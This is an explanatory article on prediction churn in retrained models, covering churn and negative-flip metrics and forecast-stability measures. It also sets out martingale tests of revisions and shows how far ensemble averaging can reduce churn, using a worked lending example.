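# Does Ensemble Averaging Reduce Prediction Churn in Retrained AI Models?

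## What changes when a model is retrained, and how is it measured?

Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which a machine-learning model and its replacement give different predictions. It arises because companies often update deployed models. For example, a lender might use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to predict whether loan applicants will default. Each month, it retrains the classifier by fitting it again on records that include the previous month's repayments, then replaces the old version. Accuracy on past applications with known outcomes barely changes from month to month, but the June version rejects some people whom the May version would have accepted, even though their applications are the same. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, describe this loan case and a clinical one, in which an update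 that improves a risk model's average performance also changes which treatment individual patients receive.

The lender could train several models, called the members of an ensemble, and combine their outputs by averaging or voting. The members of a deep ensemble are neural networks that are trained on the same data but start from different random points. Bagging, an older technique, trains each member on a different random resample of the data. The average of several models should vary less than any one of them, much as the average of ten dice varies less than a single die. Dice are independent, however, while members retrained on the same new month of records change partly in common (the shared change) and partly independently (the member-specific change). How much averaging can help depends on the proportions of shared and member-specific change.

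### Churn and the negative flip

The term "prediction churn" dates from 2016, when Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, set out the problem of successive model launches at Google. For an old model A, a new model B and a sample of *n* inputs, churn is

$$C(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[A(x_i)\neq B(x_i)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. The correct answers do not appear in the formula, so the lender can compute churn on this morning's applications without waiting years to learn who repaid. The quantity itself is older than the name: *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes that Madani and co-authors wrote of "disagreement" in 2004.

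Accuracy puts only loose limits on churn. In the standard example, from the 2016 paper, model A is right on 90% of inputs and model B on 91%. If B is right wherever A is right, and also corrects A's errors on another 1% of inputs, churn can be as low as 1%. If A is right on all of the 9% that B gets wrong, and B is right on all of the 10% that A gets wrong, churn is 19%. For any two models, churn is at least the difference in their accuracies. It is at most the sum of their error rates, because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Churn can plausibly come close to this upper limit. If the two models' errors were independent in a two-class problem, they would disagree on 0.90 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.91, or 17.2% of inputs. Retrained models usually share more of their errors than that, but churn can still be much larger than the change in accuracy. *Reducing cross-sample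 prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) reports a classifier of molecules whose accuracy moved by 1.8 percentage points on retraining while 16.1% of its predicted labels changed.

High churn also makes an improvement harder to prove. If churn is 1%, every disagreement favours B, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that labelling ten of them is enough for statistical significance. At 19%, only about 10 in 19 disagreements favour B, and the lender would need to label almost 1,000.

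Churn counts corrected errors and new errors alike. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all inputs that are negative flips. With two classes, churn is the sum of the two flip rates, and the gain in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. Churn therefore equals the gain plus twice the negative flip rate, so in the standard example the negative flip rate can range from zero to 9%. With more than two classes, a new model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which adds to churn but to neither flip rate.

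Neither a lower error rate nor fewer negative flips guarantees the other. Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model brings the negative flip rate to zero without improving the model. The measure has since spread beyond image classification, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes its use for updates to language models.

Measuring negative flips, unlike measuring churn, requires correct answers, though not for every input. When the two versions give the same prediction, both are right or both are wrong, so *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) compares an update with its predecessor by labelling only the inputs on which they differ. This works for errors that depend only on the predicted label, but not, for instance, for calibration (how well a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies), because two versions may give an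 applicant the same label with very different confidence.

### Why forecasts move when classifiers need not

Suppose the lender also forecasts how many loans will default in December, and updates the forecast every month. The difference between two successive forecasts of the same future quantity is a forecast revision. The smaller the revisions, the more stable the forecast, regardless of its accuracy. *Improving forecast stability using deep learning* (Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke, 2023) defines instability as the variability in forecasts for a specific period that comes from updating them as new observations arrive. Forecasters have many other names for it, including "jumpiness", "incongruence" and, from as early as 2007, "forecast churn", according to *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

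The shared vocabulary hides a real difference. Write any prediction as *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* stands for the inputs and *θ* for the parameters, the numbers that training sets. Between September and October both may change, to *x′* and *θ′*, and the revision splits in two:

$$f(x';\theta')-f(x;\theta)=\big[f(x';\theta)-f(x;\theta)\big]+\big[f(x';\theta')-f(x';\theta)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of newer inputs on the old model, and the second is the effect of re-estimating the parameters. Suppose the September model forecasts 105 defaults for December. Given October's figures, it forecasts 113, while the retrained October model forecasts 95. The published revision is −10, made up of +8 from the inputs and −18 from the parameters. Changing the parameters before the inputs could give a somewhat different split, so this is only one way to account for the revision. For a loan applicant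 who submits the same form in May and in June, the first bracket is zero, so any change in the prediction comes from the change in the model.

Forecasting experiments can separate the effect of retraining from the effect of newer input data. In *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability*, Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2024) compare forecasts made with the same parameters, where only the window of recent data given to the network differs. In *On the stability of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) varies how often retail sales models are retrained, from weekly to never during a test year. When a model is never retrained, its parameters stay fixed, so every revision to its forecasts must come from newer inputs.

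Forecasters expect to revise their predictions, because they know more about December in October than they did in September. A change that new information justifies is a warranted revision, and suppressing it would be a mistake. Churn researchers, by contrast, worry mostly about changes that don't improve accuracy. In both fields, a low measure of change isn't enough to show success because, as Caljon and colleagues note, a model that outputs the same constant for every input is perfectly stable and most likely very inaccurate.

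### Where the differences come from

A retrained model's predictions can change even when its training data stays the same. A neural network starts training from random numbers and reads its examples in random order, and parallel hardware adds small irregularities. A linear model with a convex loss (an error surface with a single lowest level) still ends up with essentially the same predictions. A neural network's error surface has many good solutions, and *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes how two runs on the same data can reach similar accuracy with very different predictions. Engineers often refer to this randomness as the random seed, the number that starts the random generator, although fixing the seed does not always remove the variation caused by hardware. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) likewise gives two conditions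 for such disagreement, a model class that is not convex and a training process that is random.

The sampling of training data is a second source of change. The lender's records are one sample of the borrowers it might have had, and another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different classifier even if economic conditions were the same. Prastalo and Jablonka imitate this with bootstraps. They draw as many records as the training set contains, with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. Each bootstrap contains about 63% of the original records, and any two bootstraps share about 40% of the original records.

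Predictions can also change because new data contains new information, which is different from random variation in the sample. If a large employer closes in June, the link between a steady job and repayment may weaken, and a classifier may be right to give some applicants lower scores. In practice, one monthly batch contains both a fresh random sample and new information about the world, and the churn figure doesn't separate their effects.

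Engineers also change the model itself by adding or dropping input features, choosing a larger network, changing the training objective, or storing the parameters at lower precision to save memory. These decisions and changes in the economy normally affect every member of the ensemble, so they tend to produce shared change. Separate random seeds mostly produce member-specific change. Sampled data can produce either kind, depending on whether the members train on the same sample or on different ones.

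Language models add another source of variation, random decoding. They write by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the result as near-perfect consistency. Higher temperatures cause variation unrelated to a version update. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and is asked twice, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. That would look like a negative flip even though the model had not been retrained.

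In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model version every question ten times at temperature 0.7 and compared the rates of correct answers. In one pair of models, the single answer at temperature zero switched between right and wrong on 329 questions, but the ten-sample rates showed no reliable change on 83 of them. The single answers also missed many real shifts in these rates.

### Five ways to put a number on change

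Suppose the lender's classifier outputs a probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone at 0.5 or above. Four applicants can show how three of the measures behave.

| Applicant | Old probability | New probability | Decision changes? | Absolute difference | Symmetric KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | no | 0.35 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | no | 0.04 | 0.033 |
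| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 25% | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Label disagreement is churn as defined above, and here it is one applicant in four. It counts applicant 1, whose probability changed slightly but crossed the threshold, and leaves out applicant 2, whose probability changed a lot without crossing it. The mean absolute difference averages the size of the changes and ignores the threshold. The 2018 distillation paper used it to compare two trainings of a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. The better measure for the lender depends on how it uses the output. If the probability only decides between yes and no, label disagreement matters most. If loan officers also take a second look at the less risky of the refused applicants, the size of the change matters too, because applicant 2 might have got that second look at 0.60 but would probably not get it at 0.95.

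Symmetric KL divergence compares whole probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *P* to *Q* is the sum, over the classes, of *p* ln(*p*/*q*). Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so Prastalo and Jablonka take half the sum of both directions. The predicted probabilities for applicants 1 and 3 both changed by 0.04, but the divergence is about ten times larger for applicant 3, whose predicted chance of repaying fell fivefold, from 5% to 1%. The measure is sensitive near certainty, so a few very confident predictions can dominate the average.

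For numerical forecasts, Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke proposed the symmetric mean absolute percentage change, or sMAPC. Two successive forecasts that each look *h* periods ahead overlap in *m* = *h* − 1 periods. If *a*ₖ is the older forecast for the *k*-th of those periods and *b*ₖ the newer one, then

$$\text{sMAPC}=200\%\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{|b_k-a_k|}{|a_k|+|b_k|}.$$

*On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent formula, with the same plus sign in the denominator. If the lender revises November from 90 defaults to 110 and December from 105 to 95, the two fractions are 20/200 and 10/200, and sMAPC is 15%. Zanotti prints a minus sign in the denominator, which appears to be a mistake. With positive forecasts, every fraction would then equal plus or minus one regardless of the revision's size, and the two in this example would cancel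 to zero. Even the correct formula exaggerates small revisions near zero, since a revision from 0 defaults to 1 scores the maximum of 200%. For products that sell only occasionally, Godahewa and colleagues report a different measure, which divides revisions by the typical past movement of the series.

A forecast may also be a full distribution. In its simplest version, the Wasserstein distance matches two distributions quantile by quantile, from lowest to highest, and averages the gaps. Suppose the September forecast gives equal chances to 90, 100 and 110 defaults, and the October forecast gives equal chances to 70, 100 and 130. The mean is 100 in both, so a measure of point forecasts would show no revision. The gaps are 20, 0 and 20, so the Wasserstein distance is 13.3 defaults.

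Van Belle, Wen and colleagues use this distance in a simulation of a seller who orders stock in advance and pays to change the order. Two forecasters each issue three forecasts of the same demand. The first forecaster's average might start 4 units too high, then fall to 2 too high and then 1 too high. The second's might start 4 too high, drop to 2 too low and then rise to 1 too high. Their accuracy is practically identical at every stage, and the distance from first forecast to last is 3 for both. But the distances between consecutive forecasts are 2 and 1 for the first forecaster and 6 and 3 for the second. Sellers who adjusted their orders along the way earned between 0.8% and 3.5% more with the steadier forecasts, while those who waited for the last forecast earned the same with either.

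## How much should a prediction change when new information arrives?

The seller in that simulation earned more with steadier forecasts, but a forecast that never changed would miss every revision that new information warranted. The lender wants a forecast that changes whenever new information warrants it and stays the same otherwise.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe a warranted revision directly. Call the best forecast anyone could make from the information available at the time the ideal forecast. Every published forecast is the ideal forecast plus some error, so a published revision has two parts:

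$$\text{revision}=\underbrace{(\text{new ideal}-\text{old ideal})}_{\text{warranted by new information}}+\underbrace{(\text{new error}-\text{old error})}_{\text{everything else}}.$$

The second part isn't always harmful, since it includes corrections of old mistakes. Only the sum of the parts is observable, but economists and statisticians can work out how ideal forecasts behave on average and check whether a record of real forecasts behaves the same way.

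### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) defines a forecast as efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. Outsiders rarely know what a forecaster knew, so Nordhaus tested a weaker condition that can be checked using only past forecasts. Under this condition, each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions.

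Suppose that in September the lender forecasts 100 defaults for December and sees a one-in-four chance that a large employer will close in October. If the employer closes, the October forecast will be 130; otherwise, it will be 90. The average of the possible October forecasts is 0.25 × 130 + 0.75 × 90 = 100, the same as the September forecast. If the average were 105, the lender would have had reason to forecast 105 in September.

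In general, let *Y* be the number of December defaults, *I*ₜ the lender's information in month *t*, and *F*ₜ the expected value of *Y* given that information. Then

$$E[F_{t+1}\mid I_t]=E\big[E[Y\mid I_{t+1}]\mid I_t\big]=E[Y\mid I_t]=F_t.$$

The middle step averages over everything the lender might learn by next month. That average equals what the lender believes now if next month's information includes this month's. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Earlier revisions are part of *I*ₜ, so the next revision still averages zero for a lender who knows them. Revisions are therefore uncorrelated.

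Defaults can change predictably even when the forecast should stay the same. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) shows this for a series that tends to return to its normal level. Suppose defaults are 50 above normal in September, and each month's excess is on average 80% of the previous month's. The December forecast is then 0.8³ × 50, or 25.6 above normal. If the excess falls to 40 in October, as the lender expects, the December forecast is 0.8² × 40, which is still 25.6. The forecast should change only if October's defaults differ from what the lender expected. In the paper's simulation with the same 80% rate and a target 40 periods away, the ideal probabilities hardly changed until about period 25. Because warranted revisions can be tiny for a long time and then large, a period with little revision is not evidence of a good forecaster.

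Smoothing makes revisions predictable. Suppose the employer does close and the ideal forecast jumps from 100 to 130, but the lender, not wanting to alarm its board, moves its forecast only half of the remaining distance each month. It publishes 115, then 122.5, then 126.25. The revisions are +15, +7.5 and +3.75, and anyone who saw the first could have guessed the direction of the others. If a lender overreacts, its revisions reverse direction, perhaps jumping to 145 and then returning to 130.

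Some forecasters deliberately smooth their revisions. Van Belle and colleagues quote Nordhaus's account of one who did so because "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy". In Nordhaus's own tests of macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, 50 out of 51 showed positively correlated revisions, meaning the forecasts moved too little at first and caught up later. The correlation alone doesn't establish the cause, which might be pressure from customers, a habit of reacting slowly, or the averaging of many forecasters who each react too little.

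### How much movement is too much?

Nordhaus's test concerns the direction of revisions. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use the martingale property to derive a test of the size of revisions to probabilities. They define movement as the sum of squared revisions, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so a forecaster who makes larger or more frequent revisions should, on average, become correspondingly more certain.

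The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, then

$$(q-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-q(1-q)\big]=(2p-1)(p-q).$$

The left side is movement minus uncertainty reduction. The right side averages zero because the forecaster already knows *p* and the expected value of *p* − *q* is zero by the martingale property. Adding up the steps gives the result for any length of time.

A forecaster might give a borrower a 0.5 probability of default, then 0.7, then 0.4. If the borrower then defaults, the probability becomes 1.

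| Step | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Movement is almost twice the uncertainty reduction, but the forecaster may still have been rational. Suppose an ideal forecast at 0.7 was equally likely to move to 0.4 or straight to 1, and that from 0.4 the borrower defaulted 40% of the time. Counted from the start, total movement would be 0.13 if the forecast went straight to 1 (50% probability), 0.49 if it fell to 0.4 and the borrower defaulted (20%), and 0.29 if it fell to 0.4 and the borrower repaid (30%). The average is exactly 0.25, which equals the uncertainty reduction.

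A single path is suspicious only if its total movement is extremely high. Movement can't be negative, so if a rational forecaster starting at 0.5 had total movement above 5 more than 5% of the time, the average would exceed 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin use a longer argument to lower that cutoff to about 2.07, still four times the movement in the example. Low movement on a single path is never evidence of irrationality. If a politician can lose an election only by making a gaffe, and makes none, the probability of victory can rationally rise from 0.5 to 1 in a hundred small steps, with total movement close to zero.

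With many independent paths, the eventful and uneventful ones average out, so a persistent gap between movement and uncertainty reduction is evidence that the forecaster's predictions are flawed. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when total movement is at least 3. That takes about 12 resolved events with starting probabilities of 0.5, or more than 60 with starting probabilities of 0.05. They applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over three thousand people, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. An algorithm's estimates of win probabilities during baseball games moved slightly too little. Prices on a large betting exchange moved about the right amount once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid fluctuations.

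Excess movement is often fixable. Foster and Stine fitted two models of the home team's chance of winning a basketball game, updated every 15 seconds, and tested them on 1,161 games. The cruder model gave a five-point lead the same weight in the first quarter as in the last ten seconds. Both models' probabilities moved too much. A filter that used only the better model's probabilities brought its average movement down to the expected 0.25. It also reduced mean squared error by a small but statistically clear 0.0009, which suggests that at least some of the movement had been error.

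Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Augenblick and Rabin note that a person who ignores a piece of news can still satisfy the equality, because their probabilities match those of a rational person who never received it. A lender that predicts the average default rate for every applicant until the loan ends would also pass. The test therefore needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy.

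Judging a revision to a forecast of a quantity also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. A revision of 20 defaults could be huge for one lender and trivial for another. Augenblick and Rabin show that expected movement, the sum of the squared revisions, equals the expected fall in the forecaster's variance. If the lender's September forecast has a standard deviation of 15 defaults, the squared revisions from then until the final count should add up to 225 on average. Outsiders can't check this if the lender publishes only a single number each month.

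### When steadiness is worth paying for

Both simulated forecasters in the study by Van Belle and colleagues would fail Nordhaus's test. When they start 4 units too high, the steady forecaster revises by −2 and then −1, and the jumpy one by −6 and then +3. In both cases the second revision is half the size of the first, so a seller who noticed the pattern could predict the second from the first perfectly. The simulation therefore compares two inefficient forecasters of equal accuracy, one whose errors persist and one whose errors alternate in sign. It doesn't show that smoothing an efficient forecast would be worthwhile.

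The simulation by Van Belle and colleagues does show that the damage from jumpy forecasts depends on how people use them. The simulated seller is a "newsvendor", the standard operations research term for someone who must stock a perishable product before knowing demand. At the second ordering date, adding units costs 20–30% more than at the first, and cancelling them costs 30–50% of the unit price. The surcharge and the cancellation fee both double at the last date. Van Belle and colleagues tried three strategies. The first orders the most profitable quantity at each date as if no further forecast were coming. The second orders only up to the median forecast until the last date, and the third waits for the last forecast before ordering anything.

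| Strategy | Sale price | Profit, jumpy forecasts | Profit, steady forecasts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order at each date | 10 | 162.46 | 163.81 | +0.83% |
| Median first | 10 | 162.40 | 164.41 | +1.24% |
| Wait | 10 | 150.67 | 150.67 | 0 |
| Best order at each date | 5 | 63.61 | 64.96 | +2.12% |
| Median first | 5 | 63.21 | 65.39 | +3.49% |
| Wait | 5 | 52.26 | 52.26 | 0 |

Stable forecasts mattered more when margins were thin. But waiting, which made stability irrelevant, was by far the worst strategy. Not acting on early forecasts cost sellers much more than the instability did. Sellers who ordered the best quantity at each date using the unstable forecasts earned 8% more than those who waited when the price was higher, and 22% more when it was lower.

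Accuracy alone could not have separated the two forecasters because both have a mean squared error of 7, which is the variance of the errors plus the square of the average error. All forecasts for one date have the same true value, so the variance of the errors equals the variance of the forecasts. The steady forecaster's errors of 4, 2 and 1 have a variance of 1.6 and a squared average of 5.4. The jumpy forecaster's errors of 4, −2 and 1 have a variance of 6 and a squared average of 1.

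In 2024, Pritularga and Kourentzes based a measure called "forecast congruence" on this spread. It is the standard deviation of all forecasts made for the same date, averaged over dates, so a lower figure means steadier forecasts. Godahewa and colleagues explain that accuracy and congruence can improve together up to a point because they summarise the same errors, but after that one may improve as the other worsens. In experiments with simulated demand and a consumer-goods manufacturer's data, Pritularga and Kourentzes found only a weak correlation between accuracy and congruence. Methods with good congruence and acceptable accuracy often led to better stock decisions than the most accurate methods. Even forecasts steadier than those from the true demand process could be useful, if accuracy did not fall much.

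An efficient forecast minimises squared error, whereas a warehouse operator also has to pay for changes of plan. This difference in goals is why that last finding seems to conflict with Nordhaus. In an interview published by Lokad, a supply-chain software company, Kourentzes recommended picking out a group of accurate methods, then choosing the most congruent one. Lokad's chief executive, Joannes Vermorel, described one way jumpy forecasts do harm. If a company reruns its forecast daily and reorders whenever the forecast passes a threshold, it will tend to order on the day the forecast is highest.

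A steadier forecast would help with Vermorel's problem, and some training methods penalise revisions to produce one. A better ordering rule would also help, and seems preferable when several people use the same forecast, because the warehouse can account for the cost of changing its plans in its own decision while the finance department still gets the lender's or seller's best estimate.

### How far do these tests carry over to classifiers?

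A forecast of December defaults concerns a fixed quantity, draws on information that grows over time, and can eventually be compared with the actual number. A classifier's predictions may lack any of these properties. The lender learns after some years whether an accepted applicant repaid, but usually never learns whether a refused applicant would have. When a program labels photographs, the correct label for each one exists from the start, and there is no set date when it will be revealed.

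Augenblick and Rabin's equality holds between any two dates, even if the truth is still unknown at the second. The lender could therefore score the same 10,000 applications after every monthly retraining and compare the average movement with the average fall in *p*(1 − *p*). A larger obstacle than the missing date is that the 10,000 sequences of scores would not be independent. One new model produces all of June's scores, so a single odd batch of records could move thousands of them together. Adding more applicants would not solve this, so the lender would need many retrainings.

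Information that doesn't accumulate is a more serious problem. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) extends Nordhaus's result from single numbers to whole probability distributions. The extended result requires each forecast to use at least the information behind the earlier ones, but many companies retrain on a moving window, which drops old data. If the lender uses the last 24 months and a recession is about to drop out of the window, the next model will predictably give lower default risks. Dropping the old records may be sensible if they no longer apply, but the revisions will still look inefficient.

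Wilkinson and Ferro also discuss why common measures of change can't replace signed revisions in such a test. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive forecasts is never negative, so it can average zero only if the forecast never changes. The same is true of churn and the Wasserstein distance. The lender can use these measures to see how much its predictions changed, but even a rational forecaster's predictions should change by some amount.

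How much a prediction should change depends on the data. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past applicants whose forms were identical, half of whom defaulted, and adds 50 more in a month. The number of defaults among the 50 will typically differ from 25 by 3 or 4, which moves the estimated default rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If the lender had that many records for every kind of applicant, and the estimated risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 0.3% of applicants would cross the 0.5 threshold in a month. Churn of 5% would then need some other explanation, such as a change in the economy or in the software. Real classifiers learn from applicants who are similar rather than identical, so this is a rough guide at best to how little change one ordinary batch of data can justify.

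Even a negative flip can be a warranted revision. In the path 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 1, the borrower defaulted, so with a threshold of 0.5 the second prediction was right and the third was wrong. An ideal forecaster would sometimes produce that flip, because some evidence is misleading. Rational updating therefore cannot meet a target of zero negative flips, at least where outcomes are uncertain.

Researchers have also applied these tests to language models, whose stated beliefs change as text accumulates while their parameters stay fixed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the martingale property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning from data whose order doesn't matter, and cites experiments in which language models violate it. How they violate it seems to depend on the task. In *Martingale Score* (2025), models that reasoned step by step tended to move further towards their initial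 opinions. By contrast, in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose chemical and biological experiments and receive the results in batches. The models overreacted to new data, most strongly at the first step. None of these studies involved retraining, so their results bear on how models respond to new inputs rather than on what happens when their parameters change.

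Akke and colleagues used another language model to estimate beliefs from written reasoning, and they had to correct for noise in those estimates because it makes even a rational forecaster appear to overreact. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that independent noise with variance *σ*² in each estimate adds 2*σ*² of excess movement per step. Randomness in training adds movement in the same way, but the lender shouldn't correct for it, because it is part of the score used to decide the loan. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between training runs, twelve monthly retrainings would add 0.06 of movement, about a quarter of what a rational forecaster starting at 0.5 would accumulate on the way to certainty.

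This randomness, which *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025) calls "model-induced stochasticity", is also the only kind of unwarranted change the lender can measure without knowing the ideal forecast. If the lender trains the same model twice on the same records, no new information can justify a change in an applicant's score.

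## Which part of the change can averaging remove?

Suppose the lender trains five models on the same records, each from a different random seed, and averages their scores. A month later it retrains all five with the new month of records and fresh seeds, and averages again.

For one applicant, the new records might raise every member's score by 0.03, while the new seeds change the five members' scores by +0.08, −0.05, +0.01, −0.09 and +0.10. The seed effects mostly cancel, averaging +0.01, so the ensemble's score rises by 0.04. Averaging over more members, even five hundred, would not reduce the shared 0.03.

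### The variance of an averaged change

Write member *i*'s change between two versions as

$$D_i=C+U_i,$$

where *C* is the shared change and *U*ᵢ is the member-specific change. Over many retrainings, let each member's change have variance *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between any two members' changes. Two members have only *C* in common, so the covariance of their changes, *rs*², is the variance of *C*. That leaves (1 − *r*)*s*² for *U*ᵢ. The ensemble's change is *C* plus the average of *M* independent member-specific changes, and averaging *M* independent quantities divides their variance by *M*. Therefore

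$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)=rs^2+\frac{(1-r)s^2}{M}=s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right].$$

Suppose each model's change has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the ensemble has five members. If the members' changes are independent (*r* = 0), the standard deviation of the ensemble's change is 0.045. If *r* = 0.4, it is 0.072. With unlimited members and *r* = 0.4, it would still be 0.063, because the term *rs*² doesn't depend on *M*.

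This standard formula appears in *Random Forests*, a textbook chapter by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, for averaged decision trees. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) notes that it has the same form as the risk of a portfolio split equally among correlated assets. Owning shares in more companies protects an investor against trouble at one company but not against a market crash. The paper also shows that adding one member to an ensemble of *N* lowers the variance by *s*²(1 − *r*)/[*N*(*N* + 1)]. In the lender's case with *r* = 0.4, the second member lowers the variance by 0.003 and the sixth by only 0.0002. For any value of *r*, averaging five members removes four-fifths of the member-specific variance, and averaging ten removes nine-tenths.

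The same result can be written as an effective number of members, *M*/[1 + (*M* − 1)*r*], which is 1.9 for five members and *r* = 0.4. The lender's five-model ensemble is therefore about as steady as an average of two independent models. Adding more members can't raise the effective number above 1/*r*, or 2.5.

The formula compares an ensemble with one of its own members, which may be less steady than the single model the lender would otherwise have used. If the lender gives every applicant the average default rate in its records, bagging would average many bootstrap versions of that estimate, each with about twice the variance of the original. *Random Forests* puts the correlation between any two versions at about 0.5. The floor is therefore about half the doubled variance, which equals the original variance, so bagging doesn't make the estimate steadier. Decision trees are much better suited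 to bagging, since their correlation is typically 0.05 or lower and each bootstrapped tree varies only slightly more than the original would.

The *r* in the formula is the correlation between trees at a single input over repeated draws of the training data. The textbook chapter warns against confusing it with the similarity of the fitted trees in one forest. For the lender, *r* is the correlation between two members' changes for one applicant over many retrainings. A single update supplies only one shared change per applicant, so to estimate *r* the lender would have to observe several updates or assume that applicants are similar enough to pool.

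The value of *r* also depends on the kind of update. Averaging members that differ only in their seeds can cancel the effect of new seeds, but the members may all change in the same way when trained on a new sample of records. This fits Prastalo and Jablonka's finding that deep ensembles, unlike bagging, did not consistently reduce churn between training samples.

*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) proves that the variance floor for random forests is above zero under very weak conditions. One cause is that many trees average the same records. But trees grown on separate records can also vary together, because the pattern in the data leads them to similar splits. In a simulation with 400 records, the variance levelled off within 1.3% of a separate estimate of the floor.

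O'Connell's result concerns the variance of a single prediction, but churn depends on the variance of the change in prediction between two versions. If the lender trains the versions on unrelated samples, the change has twice the variance of a single prediction, so the floor doubles too. If it keeps 23 of 24 months of records, the versions share most of their sampling error, which cancels when the lender subtracts one score from the other.

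### From variance to flips

Suppose an applicant's score is 0.45 and the lender refuses anyone at 0.50 or above. The decision flips if the score rises by at least 0.05. Assume changes in the score are normally distributed with mean zero. For one model, 0.05 is half a standard deviation, so the chance of a flip is 31%. For five members with *r* = 0.4, it is 0.69 standard deviations and the chance is 24%. For five independent members, it is 1.12 standard deviations and the chance is 13%.

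| Distance from threshold | One model | Five members, *r* = 0.4 | Unlimited members, *r* = 0.4 | Five members, *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 44% | 44% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 24% | 21% | 13% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.08% | under 0.001% |

Averaging hardly helps an applicant just below the threshold, since nearly any upward change flips the decision. It removes the largest proportion of flips far from the threshold, where only a large change can cause one. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern in image classifiers, where the negative flips that ensembles removed were typically not close to the decision boundary.

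*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* considers whether churn reflects real differences in probability or is mainly an artefact of picking the top class when the probabilities have barely changed. If nearly all churn were of the second kind, it would come from inputs very close to the decision boundary, and an ensemble would still produce some of it however many members it had.

To calculate total churn, the lender has to add up the flips at every distance from the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of applicants whose decision flips equals the average absolute change in score. For normally distributed changes, that average is about 0.8 standard deviations. Churn would be 8.0% with one model, 5.8% with five members at *r* = 0.4, and 3.6% with five independent members. Even with unlimited members at *r* = 0.4, it would still be 5.0%. Churn is proportional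 to the standard deviation, so halving churn requires cutting the variance to a quarter.

These percentages average over many possible updates. In any single update, the shared change has one value, and a larger ensemble's change tends to be closer to it. Suppose *r* = 0.4 and the shared change for the applicant at 0.45 is +0.03, which is too small to cross the threshold alone. The chance of a flip is 40% with one model, 28% with five members and almost zero with a very large ensemble. If the shared change is +0.06, the chance rises from 55% with one model to 61% with five members, and approaches 100% as the ensemble grows. The 21% in the table is the proportion of updates in which the shared change alone moves this applicant across the threshold.

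Zhao and colleagues derive the equivalent result for classifiers with many classes. They treat each member's logits for an image, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, as a random draw. If an old member's logits have mean *μ*₁ and covariance *Σ*₁, and a new member's have mean *μ*₂ and covariance *Σ*₂, then the difference between two ensembles of *m* members each has mean *μ*₁ − *μ*₂ and covariance (*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂)/*m*. Larger ensembles therefore reduce the covariance but leave the mean unchanged. The prediction for an image flips when this difference changes which class scores highest. If both ensembles use the same architecture and training data, the two means are equal and very large ensembles should almost never disagree. A new architecture usually shifts the mean, so some flips remain.

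Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) identify a related limitation in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*. An ensemble made only of new models has nothing to pull its predictions back towards the old model's when the old and new models behave differently. Their alternative also includes the old model.

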